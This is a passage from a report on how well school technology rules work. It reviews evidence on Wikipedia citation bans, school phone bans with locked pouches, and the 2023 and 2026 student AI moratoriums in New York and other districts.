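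Four years later, the campus newspaper returned to the subject in *Academic jury still out on Wikipedia*. The department had ordered professors to print the policy on every syllabus, but Andrew Lind, a history major, had not seen it on any of his, and no professor had raised it in class. He assumed it applied anyway. He usually avoided Wikipedia but sometimes read it for an overview before starting his research. Lind is only one student, but he was doing roughly what the department wanted.

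### Districts that blocked the site

At least one school district went much further than Middlebury. *School officials unite in banning Wikipedia* (Olanoff, 2007) reported that the Warren Hills Regional School District in New Jersey had blocked the site on all its computers. The high school librarian described two errors behind the concern. A teacher had found white supremacist material in the article on Martin Luther King Jr., and a student had found a count of Vietnam War deaths that was far too low. In nearby Great Meadows, a middle school librarian hung a sign over the library computers that read "Just Say 'No' to Wikipedia."

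Another district blocked Wikipedia because of CIPA, the federal filtering law. *Is Wikipedia Blocked* (Guhlin, 2008), a post on a school technology blog, quotes the person who ran the district's filter. This person feared that if students could see the nude images on Wikipedia, the district would lose its E-Rate discounts and the filter's manager might lose a job. The district had once blocked only the folder where Wikipedia kept its pictures. When Wikipedia reorganized its files, the manager couldn't find a way to separate the images from the text, so students lost access to the whole encyclopedia while staff kept it.

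Neither source shows how many districts blocked Wikipedia, and a teacher who commented on Guhlin's post wrote that it was open at school. Blocking one site also doesn't let a school control which sites students use instead. Harvard Graduate School of Education's *Truce Be Told* describes a teacher who steered students away from Wikipedia and began using other research sites, including Answer.com, which drew on Wikipedia. She later decided that Wikipedia was sometimes the best place to start.

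### What students did despite the warnings

Alison Head and Michael Eisenberg of the University of Washington surveyed students at six American colleges in the spring of 2009 and received 2,318 responses. They also held focus groups with 86 students. According to the University of Washington's *UW study finds Wikipedia first stop for many student researchers* (2010), 52% of survey respondents frequently used Wikipedia for background information, even if an instructor advised against it. Only 22% rarely or never used it for coursework (Miller, *Students Use Wikipedia Early and Often*, 2010).

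Students used Wikipedia alongside other sources. In *How today's college students use Wikipedia for course-related research* (2010), Head and Eisenberg report that 85% of students used it for background on a topic, fewer than used course readings (97%), Google (95%) or scholarly databases (93%), but far more than went to librarians (45%). Head said that students knew the site's limits when they used it.

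These figures show that warnings did not stop most students, but without a comparison group they can't show whether warnings reduced use. The sample also left out first-year students at four-year colleges and had an average grade of B+, so it probably leans toward experienced and successful students. A George Mason University student informally polled 30 classmates, and 18 said most of their professors had forbidden Wikipedia. Of those 18, 15 often used it anyway, but the poll is too small to do more than illustrate the pattern.

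The best figures for younger students come from their teachers. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Do Research in the Digital World* (2012) surveyed 2,462 middle and high school teachers, and 75% said their students were very likely to use Wikipedia or a similar site for a typical research assignment. Only search engines ranked higher, at 94%, while 12% of teachers said students were very likely to use printed books other than textbooks. Nearly all the teachers (97%) worked in schools with internet filters, so either few of those filters blocked Wikipedia or students read it elsewhere.

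All of these teachers taught Advanced Placement courses, which are college-level classes for high school students, or belonged to the National Writing Project, a teacher training network, so they are not typical. They were also reporting their beliefs about their students. They reported their own Wikipedia use too, which Turnitin's *Wikipedia Use Among Teachers*, citing Pew, puts at 87%, compared with 53% among adult internet users. Any who told students to avoid the site probably used it themselves.

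### How a footnote rule can hide a habit

David White, an education researcher at the University of Oxford, interviewed British and American students in their last years of school and first year of university. In *The Learning Black Market* (2011), he wrote that teachers had told most of them not to use Wikipedia, so they kept their use secret. They searched Google, read the Wikipedia article, and cited the references at the bottom. One student said that teachers "don't fail you but you get ridiculed in front of everyone" for citing the site. White was still analyzing his data and didn't report how many students hid their use.

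Under Middlebury's ban on citing Wikipedia, a student could read about the Shimabara Rebellion there, copy the false claim about the Jesuits, and cite a book from the article's reference list without opening it. The footnote would comply with the rule, but the error would still be in the paper, and the professor could not tell where it came from. Middlebury's professors knew that students relied on Wikipedia partly because students had cited it. If students kept reading the site but stopped citing it, a count of Wikipedia footnotes would fall to zero and the rule would look like a complete success.

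Students also learn that they can lose marks for an honest footnote but not for a misleading one. *To cite or not to cite* (2007), a short blog post published the day the Middlebury news broke, predicted that the policy would lead more students to copy from Wikipedia without citing it. Rules on disclosing AI use may create the same incentive.

In a later experiment, researchers gave 175 Florida students, from fourth grade to graduate school, a simulated page of search results for a project on Burmese pythons. *The Wikipedia research conundrum*, an article from the library cooperative OCLC, reports that only 27% of those who found Wikipedia helpful also considered it citable. Teachers' warnings usually stress that anyone can edit the site, and School Library Journal (2019) quotes elementary students who repeated such warnings from their teachers and parents. In the experiment, though, students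 who mentioned that anyone can edit Wikipedia were about as likely to choose it as helpful as students who did not, at just over 50% and 54%.

Experienced scholars seem to have the habit too. American Libraries, describing the same project, reports that they used Wikipedia more than novices did but hesitated to cite it or talk about it.

### What the rule may have achieved

The Middlebury department wanted papers to rest on better sources. It wasn't trying to stop students from reading Wikipedia, so continued reading isn't evidence that its rule failed. A student who finds a book through Wikipedia, reads it and cites it has done what the department asked. A student who never opened the book could write the same footnote, but a professor can ask for page numbers or question the student about the book.

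A ban on citation is also easier to enforce than a ban on reading, because professors have to read students' papers anyway, while nobody can check what students read at home. The department also didn't have to show that Wikipedia was worse than other encyclopedias, since it accepted none of them. Fung, in *Wikipedia debate carries on*, reports that Jason Mittell, who taught media studies at Middlebury, asked at a campus forum whether professors objected to Wikipedia's open editing (the "wiki-" part) or to its being an encyclopedia (the "-pedia" part). The rule left this unclear because it named only Wikipedia.

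The OCLC result fits the view that students accepted the standard, since most of those who found Wikipedia useful would not cite it. But students learned not to cite encyclopedias long before Wikipedia existed, so the rules of the 2000s can't be the only cause. No one appears to have compared Middlebury papers from before and after 2007 to see whether the sources improved.

Other instructors did not make Middlebury's distinction between citing Wikipedia and reading it. *Wiki-hacking*, written by college teachers, reports easily finding dozens of online syllabi that forbade students to consult or cite Wikipedia and gave no reason. By those instructors' standard, a ban fails if students keep reading the site. A ban without a reason also doesn't teach students how to judge other websites.

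### Teaching students to check sources

Librarians had suggested an alternative to bans from the start. Steven Bell of Temple University told Jaschik that colleges should teach students to use other sources to test whether a Wikipedia article could be trusted. The Stanford History Education Group, a research team led by Sam Wineburg, later built lessons around a similar skill, which it called lateral reading. The team had watched professional fact-checkers and found that they quickly left an unfamiliar website and searched for what others had written about it, often starting with Wikipedia.

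In 2019 the team tested its lessons in a government course that every high school student in Lincoln, Nebraska, had to take. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) compared 271 students who took six lessons with 228 who had the usual classes, and found that the first group improved significantly more. Andrews (2022), in the Stanford news article *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online*, reports that their scores doubled but still reached only half the possible points. Andrews calls the trial a randomized experiment, but the paper's abstract describes a matched comparison, which leaves more room for the two groups to have differed from the start.

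*Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed results. Four instructors at a public university each taught some sections of a civics course with lateral reading lessons and some without. Afterward, students judged four kinds of online material. The table shows the share who both investigated the source and reached the right conclusion.

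| Material to judge | With lessons (136 students) | Without lessons (94 students) |
|---|---|---|
| News story | 43.7% | 1.1% |
| Photograph | 28.7% | 1.1% |
| Science or medical article | 24.3% | 0.0% |
| Evidence behind a claim | 14.2% | 1.2% |

After adjusting for other differences, Brodsky and colleagues estimated that the lessons multiplied the odds of full success on a problem by 36. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 7 to 185, because almost nobody in the other sections succeeded at all. The lessons helped a great deal, but 39% of the students who took them did not fully succeed on any problem.

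The lessons also encouraged students to use Wikipedia to check other sites. Students who took the lessons reported doing so more often than other students, but they did not trust Wikipedia significantly more. Brodsky and colleagues suggest that earlier warnings from teachers and librarians may explain why attitudes toward Wikipedia were hard to change.

Those warnings may also have led students to reject Wikipedia when it was the better source. In *Measuring what matters*, Breakstone, McGrew and Smith (2024) asked ninth graders to choose the better starting point for research. In one version, the options were a Wikipedia article with more than 200 linked citations and a personal page on Duke University's website that reproduced material from the National Rifle Association, a gun rights group. Before taking five hour-long lessons, 92% chose an answer that rejected Wikipedia and treated the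 university address as a sign of reliability, and only 6% answered correctly. Afterward, 59% answered correctly. The share who investigated a different website's backers rose from 7% to 61%. All the students had the same teacher, who helped design the lessons, and the study had no comparison group.

These results are encouraging compared with those of the internet safety lessons that districts adopted under federal law, because students changed what they did on live websites as well as what they knew. But the test asked them to judge a source, and they may not take the same trouble over homework. Self-reports can't show whether they do. Before the lessons, the students in Brodsky and colleagues' study said they checked sources somewhere between "sometimes" and "often," but only 7% fully succeeded on at least one problem.

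Lessons also take far more time than passing a rule. Middlebury's history department passed its policy in about three minutes, while the school lessons took five or six class periods, and the Lincoln teachers needed training first. A quicker version may be possible. *Fact Checking 101* (Wineburg, 2025) describes six online modules that took students at Georgia State University 150 minutes in total. Instructors only had to list them on the course schedule. Scores among 3,488 students rose by 18% over a semester, though Wineburg, whose team designed the modules, mentions no comparison group.

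## School phone bans

Phone bans are easier to enforce than Wikipedia bans because a teacher can see a phone in a student's hand, while a professor cannot see what students read at home. Researchers have also measured phone bans better than any other school technology rule, because they can follow thousands of schools before and after a ban using test scores, suspension records and phone location data.

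### Kinds of phone rule

Phone rules differ in when students must put their phones away and where the phones go. Under a "no-show" rule, students keep their phones out of sight in a pocket or backpack. Some schools collect phones at the start of each class. Others collect them at the entrance, allow them only in lockers, or ban them from campus. Nearly 5,000 American schools now use lockable fabric pouches, whose main supplier is Yondr. Students lock their phones in the pouches when they arrive, carry the pouches all day, and unlock them on a magnetic base when they leave.

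*The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 Gallup survey of about 1,200 public school students. In the survey, 39% said their school banned phones all day, 48% said it allowed them at times such as lunch, and 13% said it had no schoolwide restriction. The most common storage rule was keeping phones out of sight ("no-show"), at 49%, followed by lockers at 16% and pouches at 8%.

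Florida passed the first statewide restriction in 2023, and it covered only instructional time. By November 2026, at least 40 states and the District of Columbia had banned or restricted phones in school (Barshay, 2026, *Three studies in a row show teeny-tiny or zero academic gains*). Some of these laws are stricter than Florida's 2023 law. Missouri requires a ban for the whole school day, and Kansas is one of four states where students may not have access to their phones at all during school (Axios, 2026). Even in states with strict laws, enforcement varies because some schools leave it to individual teachers.

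### A national test of locked pouches

Allcott and colleagues obtained Yondr's records of 4,607 public schools that had bought phone pouches. They studied middle and high schools that first used the pouches between the 2022–23 and 2024–25 school years. The test score analysis included 1,777 of these schools and about 40,000 that had not adopted pouches in that period.

Schools adopted the pouches in different years, so the researchers used a staggered difference-in-differences design that compared each year's adopters only with schools that had no pouches.

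Schools that chose pouches were more often in cities (58%, compared with 27% of other schools) and had much lower average test scores. The researchers gave more weight to comparison schools that resembled the adopters, and found that the two groups' scores had followed similar paths before the pouches arrived. A company with an interest in the result supplied the data, but the researchers published their analysis plan in advance. In a teacher survey, about 23% of adopting schools reported another major change around the same time, such as a new principal or curriculum, which could also have affected the results.

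### Whether students used their phones less

Teachers in schools with pouches estimated that the share of students using phones in class for personal reasons had fallen from 61% to 13%. Teachers' estimates also fell by 25 percentage points in schools without pouches, many of which had probably tightened their rules in milder ways, so the drop was 23 points larger in schools with pouches. Teachers also had to remember what classes were like before the change. Their satisfaction with the school's phone policy rose from 26% to 75% after pouches arrived, so some may have remembered earlier classes as worse than they were.

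Location signals from phone apps, called pings, provide a check that does not depend on memory. Allcott and colleagues bought estimates of how many phones were active at each school in each hour from Advan, a company that tracks about 35 million phones. They took the weekday count between 10 and 11 a.m., subtracted the weekend count for the same hour, corrected for activity at night, and divided by each school's enrollment.

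This measure fell by about 16% in the first year of pouches and 19% in the second. By the third year it had fallen by about 25%, which the paper reports as roughly 30% because it uses a logarithmic scale.

Pings have several weaknesses as a measure of student phone use:

- The data do not separate students from teachers, visitors or people walking past.
- A phone that is switched on inside a pouch can still send pings.
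- The company sees only phones whose owners have allowed an app to share their location, and it may see few children's phones.

Suppose 1,000 phones are active at a school, 200 of them belonging to adults, and the count falls by 250, or 25%. If the adults changed nothing, student activity fell by 31%. If 300 of the remaining signals also come from phones locked in pouches, student use fell by 69%. Allcott and colleagues therefore treat the fall in pings as a conservative lower bound on the fall in student use. Pings do show when the change happened, because activity in the two groups of schools followed similar paths until the pouches arrived and then separated. But schools with more pings had only slightly more phone use by teachers' estimates (a correlation of about 0.16, where 1 would be a perfect match), so pings are a poor guide to phone use at any single school.

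### What changed for students

Researchers usually report effects on test scores and surveys in standard deviations, a measure of how much students' results vary. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

| Outcome | What Allcott and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Suspensions | Up about 16% in the first year, with no clear difference later |
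| Well-being | Down 0.20 standard deviations in the first year, up 0.16 by the third |
| Test scores | Average change of −0.002, with gains above 0.008 ruled out |
| Attendance | Gains above 0.06 percentage points ruled out |
| Attention in class | No clear improvement |
| Expected online bullying | No clear change |

At California's suspension rates, the first-year increase would mean about five more suspended students in a school of 1,000. Thomas Dee, one of the researchers, told K-12 Dive that the increase could come from students resisting the ban or behaving worse without their phones.

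The early drop in well-being and the later gain came mostly from different schools, although Stanford University's *National study of school cellphone bans shows benefits are not immediate* presents the pattern as a school community adjusting to a new rule. Schools that adopted pouches in 2022–23 saw little change in the first year and improvement afterward. The large drop came from schools that adopted them in 2024–25. The data on those schools stop after one year, so they may or may not improve as the earlier schools did. Few schools had survey data, and the average effect on well-being across all years was negative but not statistically significant.

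The average effect on test scores combines opposite results for high schools and middle schools. High school math scores rose by 0.024 standard deviations, or about 0.9 percentiles, while middle school scores fell by about half as much. The researchers speculate that younger students may replace phones with other distractions and that middle schools had less phone use to begin with.

The finding on attention is weak because schools that adopted pouches were already trending differently from other schools beforehand. The bullying measure is students' own estimate of how likely a schoolmate was to bully them online, not a count of incidents. These survey results are also much less precise than the test score results and could miss a modest benefit.

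Pouches did not remove phones entirely, so a perfect ban might do more. Allcott and colleagues used simple arithmetic to estimate how much more. If pouches cut use by 80%, as teachers' reports suggest, a complete ban could raise scores by at most about 0.01 standard deviations. If they cut use by only 20%, the limit would be 0.04. The calculation assumes that each further reduction in phone use helps as much as the last. The researchers also found no consistent link between results and Yondr's own ratings of how well each school used the pouches.

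### The Florida district

*The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes* (Figlio and Özek, 2025) studies one of the country's ten largest districts, which had stricter rules than Florida's law. From August 2023, students had to keep phones silenced and in their bags all day, including at lunch. Staff could confiscate a phone until the end of the day, and after a grace period of about a month, schools could suspend students who broke the rule.

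Every school in the district had the same ban, so Figlio and Özek compared the third of schools with the most phone use before the ban to the third with the least. They measured phone use by pings in the spring before the ban, and subtracted the pings on days when only teachers were at work to remove adults from the count. If a ban helps mainly by reducing phone use, schools with more phone use beforehand should gain more.

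In the second year, test scores rose 0.6 percentiles more in the schools with heavy phone use than in the other schools. On the spring tests, which affect school ratings and whether students move up a grade, the difference was 1.1 percentiles. Boys gained more than girls, and students in middle and high schools gained more than younger ones. Unexcused absences also fell, which may account for nearly half of the gain in middle and high schools.

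The district's average score rose by 2 to 3 percentiles over the same period, far more than the estimated effect of 0.6. The ban may have helped schools with little phone use too, in which case the estimate is too low. But the same state law also required districts to block social media on school networks and teach students about its effects, and other causes could have raised scores everywhere. The comparison between schools does not show how much of the districtwide rise came from the ban.

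When the grace period ended, the suspension rate more than doubled from one month to the next and was 25% higher than in the same month a year earlier. Comparing the two groups of schools, Figlio and Özek estimated that in its first year the ban raised suspensions by 12% and in-school suspensions, which keep students in the building but out of class, by about 20%. Most of these effects faded in the second year, though some continued in middle and high schools.

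Most of the increase was among Black students, whose in-school suspensions rose by about 30%, with no significant change for white or Hispanic students. Figlio told Chalkbeat (*A new study confirms a hunch*) that Black students also seemed to receive fewer of the benefits, but the evidence for this is less clear. Averaged over the year's three tests, the gain for white students was about one percentile, and the gain for Black students was smaller and not statistically significant. On the spring tests, the gains were nearly equal, at 1.4 and 1.2 percentiles. The records do not show whether Black students broke the phone rule more often or whether staff punished them more often for the same conduct.

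At Dothan Preparatory Academy, an Alabama middle school, Charles Longshore, then the assistant principal, enforced the phone ban by keeping each confiscated phone until a parent came for it. Some students went without their phones for days because their parents worked several jobs, and few students brought a phone in again. Longshore told Chalkbeat that fights became much rarer and that the number of students he sent to summer school fell from about 80 to 20, although state test scores did not change significantly. This is one administrator's account of one school, but it suggests that a district can enforce a ban without suspending students or otherwise taking them out of class.

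### The newest results

In November 2026, researchers from Harvard, Dartmouth and the testing organization NWEA released a second national study of pouches, *Phone-Free Schools and Achievement Growth* (Burland, Carminucci and colleagues, 2026). It followed 3.3 million students at 4,600 schools over five school years. Of these schools, 844 used pouches, according to NPR's *Does locking up a student's cellphone improve test scores?* (2026). Burland and colleagues could measure how much each student learned during the year because they had each student's fall and spring scores on the same test, while Allcott and colleagues had only school averages from many different state tests.

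Students in schools with pouches gained about 0.01 standard deviations more a year in math and reading. Barshay gives the combined figure as 0.0087, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 50.3rd. Burland and colleagues equate this to one to two extra weeks of instruction, and to about half of the annual decline in scores that began around 2013. Barshay notes that many education researchers consider an effect ten times as large to be small. Tom Kane, one of the researchers, replied that a pouch costs only about $25, while tutoring can cost thousands of dollars per student. Pouches for a school of 1,000 students would cost about $25,000, not counting the staff time to run them.

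Phone activity, measured by pings, fell about 20%, close to the earlier study's estimate, and school staff reported that the share of students misusing phones in class fell 28 percentage points. The gains did not differ significantly between elementary, middle and high schools, so the middle school losses that Allcott and colleagues found may not replicate. Students who began the year with low scores did not gain more than others. Fewer students had a large drop in reading, which suggests that pouches may help a small group who would otherwise have had a bad year.

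The researchers also looked at state laws that took effect in 2025–26. Reading growth was about 0.015 standard deviations higher in states with all-day bans, and math growth was 0.019 higher in states that banned phones during lessons. This is weak evidence that the laws helped, because achievement trends in the states that passed them already differed from those in other states.

Earlier evidence came mostly from Europe, where researchers asked school leaders when they had introduced their bans. Allcott and colleagues summarize three of these studies. In England, Beland and Murphy found higher test scores, especially among low-achieving students. In Sweden, Kessel, Hardardottir and Tyrefors found no academic effect. In Norwegian middle schools, Abrahamsson found better grades for girls, fewer mental health consultations and less bullying. Figlio and Özek note that the English study covers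 bans only up to 2012, the Swedish one up to 2016 and the Norwegian one up to 2018. School leaders may also misremember when their bans began, and the schools chose to ban phones on their own.

### Why the studies disagree

The American studies are closer than their headlines suggest. The table converts their main results into percentiles.

| Study | Rule | Comparison schools | Effect on test scores |
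|---|---|---|---|
| Figlio and Özek | Phones out of sight all day, with penalties | Schools with little phone use, under the same rule | +0.6 in the second year |
| Allcott and colleagues | Locked pouches | Similar schools without pouches | About −0.1, and at most +0.3 |
| Burland and colleagues | Locked pouches | Similar schools without pouches | About +0.3 a year |

Strictness alone does not explain the pattern, since the largest gain came from a no-show rule. The gains may depend on how much each rule changed existing practice. In the teacher survey that Allcott and colleagues used, 62% of the adopting schools already had a no-show rule, so their study mostly measures the benefit of replacing a weak ban with a strong one. The Florida district began enforcing a ban with confiscation and suspensions, and its pings fell to about a third of their earlier level within two months. That drop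 is not directly comparable with the 16% drop for pouches, because Figlio and Özek subtracted pings from adults' phones, but student behavior may have changed more in Florida.

The effect of a ban also depends on how much students used their phones before it. In the United States, 67% of teenagers owned a smartphone in 2015 and 88% did in 2021, so European results from a decade ago may understate or misdescribe what a ban would do now.

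Many comparison schools without pouches also reduced phone use in other ways, which shrinks the gap that a study can detect. When Allcott and colleagues left out schools that had changed their phone rules, the average effect on scores stayed near zero, though the estimate was less certain. In Florida, the ban covered every comparison school, which probably lowered the estimate.

The studies' most important disagreement is over whether gains grow with time. Burland and colleagues find that gains grow a little each year through at least the third, which would add up to almost one percentile after three years of pouches. Allcott and colleagues find that scores fell slightly at the schools that had used pouches longest and rose slightly at the newest adopters. Neither study has many schools with three years of data, so for now a district can reasonably expect a gain of between zero and about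 one percentile over a few years.

### Why schools could enforce this rule

Phone bans require far less technical skill than web filters. To run a filter, a district has to configure a product whose blocklists it cannot read, and it may never learn what the filter missed. With a phone ban, an aide at the door can check whether each student's phone is in its pouch, and a school of 150 students can do this as well as New York City can.

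Teachers' support for phone bans also helps. In a survey that Figlio and Özek cite, 72% of high school teachers called phone distraction a major problem in their classrooms. That gives teachers a reason to cooperate that the librarians who objected to internet filters did not have.

Still, a rule can fail even when breaches are easy to see. Before adopting pouches, most of the schools had a no-show rule, yet teachers estimated that 61% of students were using their phones in class. Enforcing that rule requires each teacher to notice the phone, interrupt the lesson and perhaps argue with the student, several times a day. Pouches replace most of those confrontations with one check in the morning. Students can still get around pouches, and the rule needs exceptions. The Florida district lets students use phones to monitor a documented health condition, and some disabled students have a legal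 right to a device as part of their education plans.

Phone bans burden students and families as well as staff. In the Gallup survey, parents tended to support pouches and students tended to oppose them by about the same margin. Parents worry about reaching a child in an emergency, and 56% of parents in a 2024 National Parents Union poll wanted students to have their phones at some times of the day.

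Parents in the Gallup survey expected pouches to help most with mental health, then with how well students get along, and then with test scores. So far the evidence supports only small gains in scores and a possible gain in well-being after a difficult first year. One likely reason is that a student without a phone may listen to the teacher, talk to a friend or watch videos on a school laptop. Data from phone pings don't show which of these the student is doing.

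Most phone use happens outside school. A seven-hour school day, 180 days a year, covers about a fifth of a teenager's waking hours. Students can still stay up late on their phones and receive cruel messages at home. The Center for Education Policy Research's *Strict Cell Phone Bans Restore 1–2 Weeks of Student Learning Each Year* notes that much less is known about the effects of phones outside school, where a district has little authority.

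## Bans and classroom rules on AI tools

Generative AI is harder for schools to control than phones because students can use it at home and hand in the result. Districts nevertheless first tried to control it with web filters, which they already had.

### The 2023 blocks on ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that can write essays and answer homework questions, in November 2022. Los Angeles, the country's second-largest district, blocked it in December, and New York City, the largest, did the same in January 2023. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, lists Seattle and Oakland, California, among the districts that followed. Chicago and Philadelphia left the site open, according to Chalkbeat's *New York City schools blocked ChatGPT*. A spokesperson for Baltimore County, Maryland, said the district had blocked the site on student devices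 without creating or changing any policy. A district can block a website by changing its filter settings, so it does not need a new written rule.

New York's block covered the education department's devices and networks, Chalkbeat reported. Students could still open ChatGPT on a home computer or a phone with its own data plan, and schools could request access to study the technology. A spokesperson cited "negative impacts on student learning" and concerns about the safety and accuracy of the content. The Los Angeles school district said it wanted to "protect academic honesty" while it assessed the risks and benefits. Adam Stevens, a Brooklyn history teacher, thought the block was counterproductive and said people had raised the same fears about Google 15 or 20 years earlier.

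New York changed course in May 2023. In the essay *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*, David Banks (2023), then the city's schools chancellor, wrote that the early caution was justified but that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what AI could do for students and teachers. He argued that students would work in a world where understanding AI was crucial. He had consulted technology companies and the city's own teachers, and he described a Queens middle school where students asked ChatGPT questions and then researched whether its answers were accurate. In August, the Los Angeles superintendent said the district there was also looking into a more permissive policy.

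Neither the January announcement nor Banks's essay gave figures on whether the block had reduced students' use of ChatGPT, reduced cheating or improved learning. The city's filter could have counted attempts to open the site at school, but not use at home. Comparing essays that students wrote in class with essays they wrote at home, before and after the block, would have been more informative. Because the block did not restrict home use, that comparison might well have shown no change.

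### New York's second ban

New York's approach stayed fairly permissive for three years. In March 2026, according to Government Technology, the school system issued "traffic light" guidance. It put students' use of AI for research and creative projects under yellow, meaning principals and teachers should proceed with caution. Officials postponed the rules on academic integrity.

On September 2, 2026, eight days before the start of school, Mayor Zohran Mamdani and the current chancellor, Kamar Samuels, announced a one-year moratorium. The table combines *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) with the policy as posted in *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* (New York City Public Schools).

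| Group | Rule for 2026–27 |
|---|---|
| Preschool through grade 8 (nearly 600,000 students) | No software in which students use generative AI themselves |
| All high school students | Two required 45-minute lessons on AI |
| Up to 50,000 high school students | One of five pilot programs, for no more than about one class period a week |
| High school students in career programs | AI tools that the coursework requires, with a teacher supervising |
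| Students with disabilities and English learners | May keep the tools they need |
| Teachers | May use AI to plan lessons, but not to grade or to make decisions about students |

Mamdani said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary or middle school students, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit (NYC Mayor's Office transcript, 2026). Banks had considered AI's potential reason enough to let students use it, while Mamdani wanted evidence of benefit first. Mamdani had no evidence that a ban helps students either, but a one-year limit and a promised review make it easier to correct a mistake.

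Los Angeles also announced a moratorium on AI use by all students on district-owned devices (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*). In October, Frederick County's school board voted 6–1 to restrict AI from preschool through grade 12, weeks after the district had introduced Google's Gemini (TechSpot, 2026, *School district makes dramatic U-turn on AI*).

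A coalition of students, parents, educators and experts will report on New York's policy in April 2027, but it will have trouble measuring the effects. City officials admitted they have little hard data on how much AI schools were already using, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026), so there is no clear baseline. All elementary and middle schools stopped using AI at once, so the city has no comparison group. New limits on screen time began the same month as the ban, so if reading scores rise, the cause could be less AI, less time on laptops, or neither.

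The high school pilots would be easier to study, because schools have to apply for them. If more schools apply than the city can accept, it could choose among them by lottery and compare the winners with the losers. But officials have said they will review applications case by case. Gould (2026) reported in *AI wary NYC students say the tech is still sneaking into classrooms* that the pilots had not started as of early October.

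### What students say they would do under a ban

Much of the research on AI rules measures what students say they would do. The most detailed survey comes from Middlebury College, whose history department wrote the 2007 rule on Wikipedia. The college has no general AI policy and lets departments and instructors decide. In *Generative AI in Higher Education*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) asked students how likely they would be to use AI under four rules. Their analysis covers 634 students who answered between December 2024 and February 2025.

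| Rule | Students likely or extremely likely to use AI (intention) |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 52.5% |
| No explicit policy | 42.2% |
| Allowed if cited | 40.9% |
| Ban | 13.3% |

In a class of 30 that matched these answers, about 16 students would be likely to use AI with no restriction, and four would be likely to use it under a ban. Students were less willing to use AI when the instructor said nothing than when the instructor openly allowed it, so some apparently take silence as a warning.

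The survey probably overstates the effect of a ban. Each student rated all four rules in the same question, which made the contrast between them obvious, and students risked nothing by telling a researcher they would obey. Only about a quarter of the college's students responded. To address the contrast problem, Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Carvajal and colleagues (2025) that randomly assigned each student to one scenario. That experiment also measured only intended use, which a ban lowered by 20.7 percentage points among men and 37.2 points among women.

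At Middlebury, too, men were substantially more likely than women to say they would use AI despite a ban. Women may be more inclined to follow rules, or less inclined to admit that they would break them. If women do comply more, a ban would widen the gap in AI use. In the survey, 89.0% of men and 78.6% of women already used it.

### What students did

There is less evidence on what students did when a rule applied to them. In a second study at the same college, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) brought 211 undergraduates into computer labs in spring 2025. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A random draw decided which labs could use AI. Students put their phones away, and two proctors in each lab used a seating chart to watch for violations.

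About 70% of students used AI where the researchers allowed it, and almost none did where they forbade it. Students therefore obey a ban when somebody is watching their screens and the work takes an hour or less. These conditions are much closer to an exam or a supervised writing lesson than to homework.

Right after writing, both groups took a short test that banned notes, the internet and AI. The share of students who later admitted breaking these rules was 9.6 percentage points higher in the group that had been allowed to use AI while writing. Proctors saw a smaller difference of 5.6 points, which could be due to chance. The students who had been allowed to use AI had a ChatGPT tab open on their computers, so allowing AI for one part of a task may make a ban on the next part harder to follow.

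*Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (Fowles, Falor and colleagues, 2026) compared students' work outside class in two semesters of a programming course at Utah State University. The course prohibited AI on assignments in fall 2024 and encouraged students to experiment with it in fall 2025. In both years, students had to install software that recorded every keystroke and paste. Pasted text made up 61.0% of the characters students entered in 2024 and 68.1% in 2025.

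If the 2024 ban had worked as well as the one in the Middlebury labs, allowing AI might have produced a much larger jump. The small difference suggests that many students were already using AI in 2024, but there are other explanations:

- Fowles and colleagues counted any insertion of more than two characters as a paste, which could include students moving their own code. Some of the 61.0% therefore had nothing to do with AI.
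- Students who broke the 2024 rule could have retyped the AI's code to hide it, since they knew about the recording software.
- The 2025 course added a weekly interview in which students had to explain their code to a teaching assistant, which may have discouraged them from pasting work they did not understand.

The logs measure behavior, but they record pasting and not AI use.

All these results come from college students. Younger students do more of their work in front of a teacher, where a ban should work about as well as it did in the labs. High school homework is closer to the programming assignments. New York teachers describe AI use on papers and homework as widespread (Gould, 2026, *NYC students face AI ban in new school year*), but they can only report the cases they suspect.

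### Whether obeying a ban helps students learn

In the Middlebury experiment, the students who obeyed the ban learned less. Students with access to AI scored 7.2 points higher out of 100 on the test that followed, and 3.9 points higher on another test a week later, when nobody could use AI. The second difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Rule-breaking on the first test accounts for perhaps a fifth of the 7.2-point difference.

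The gain depended on how students used the tool. Most asked ChatGPT to explain things and still had an advantage a week later, but the few who mainly had it write for them did not. However, students chose how to use it, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as motivation.

The experiment also gave everyone the same time limit, which leaves out the biggest worry about homework, that a student who can finish an essay in five minutes with AI may stop there and learn nothing from it. At Utah State, where students did the work in their own time, neither exam scores nor the time spent on assignments changed significantly after the course allowed AI. The weekly interviews may explain both results, so the results don't show what would happen if a school allowed AI and changed nothing else.

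Contractor and Reyes note that other experiments have tested ways to steer students toward better uses of AI. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave students in Turkish high school math classes an AI tutor that offered teacher-written hints instead of full solutions. This kind of steering raised students' later scores when they worked without AI in some experiments but not all. A rule that allows only hints or explanations is therefore promising, but a teacher can't easily check whether a student at home asked a chatbot for a hint or for the answer.

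### Why AI writing is hard to prove

If a student copies from Wikipedia, a teacher can find the source by searching for a copied sentence. A chatbot composes new text for each request, so there is usually no source to find. Teachers can't identify AI use by looking for similar essays either, since essays from the Middlebury students who could use AI were no more alike than essays from those who could not.

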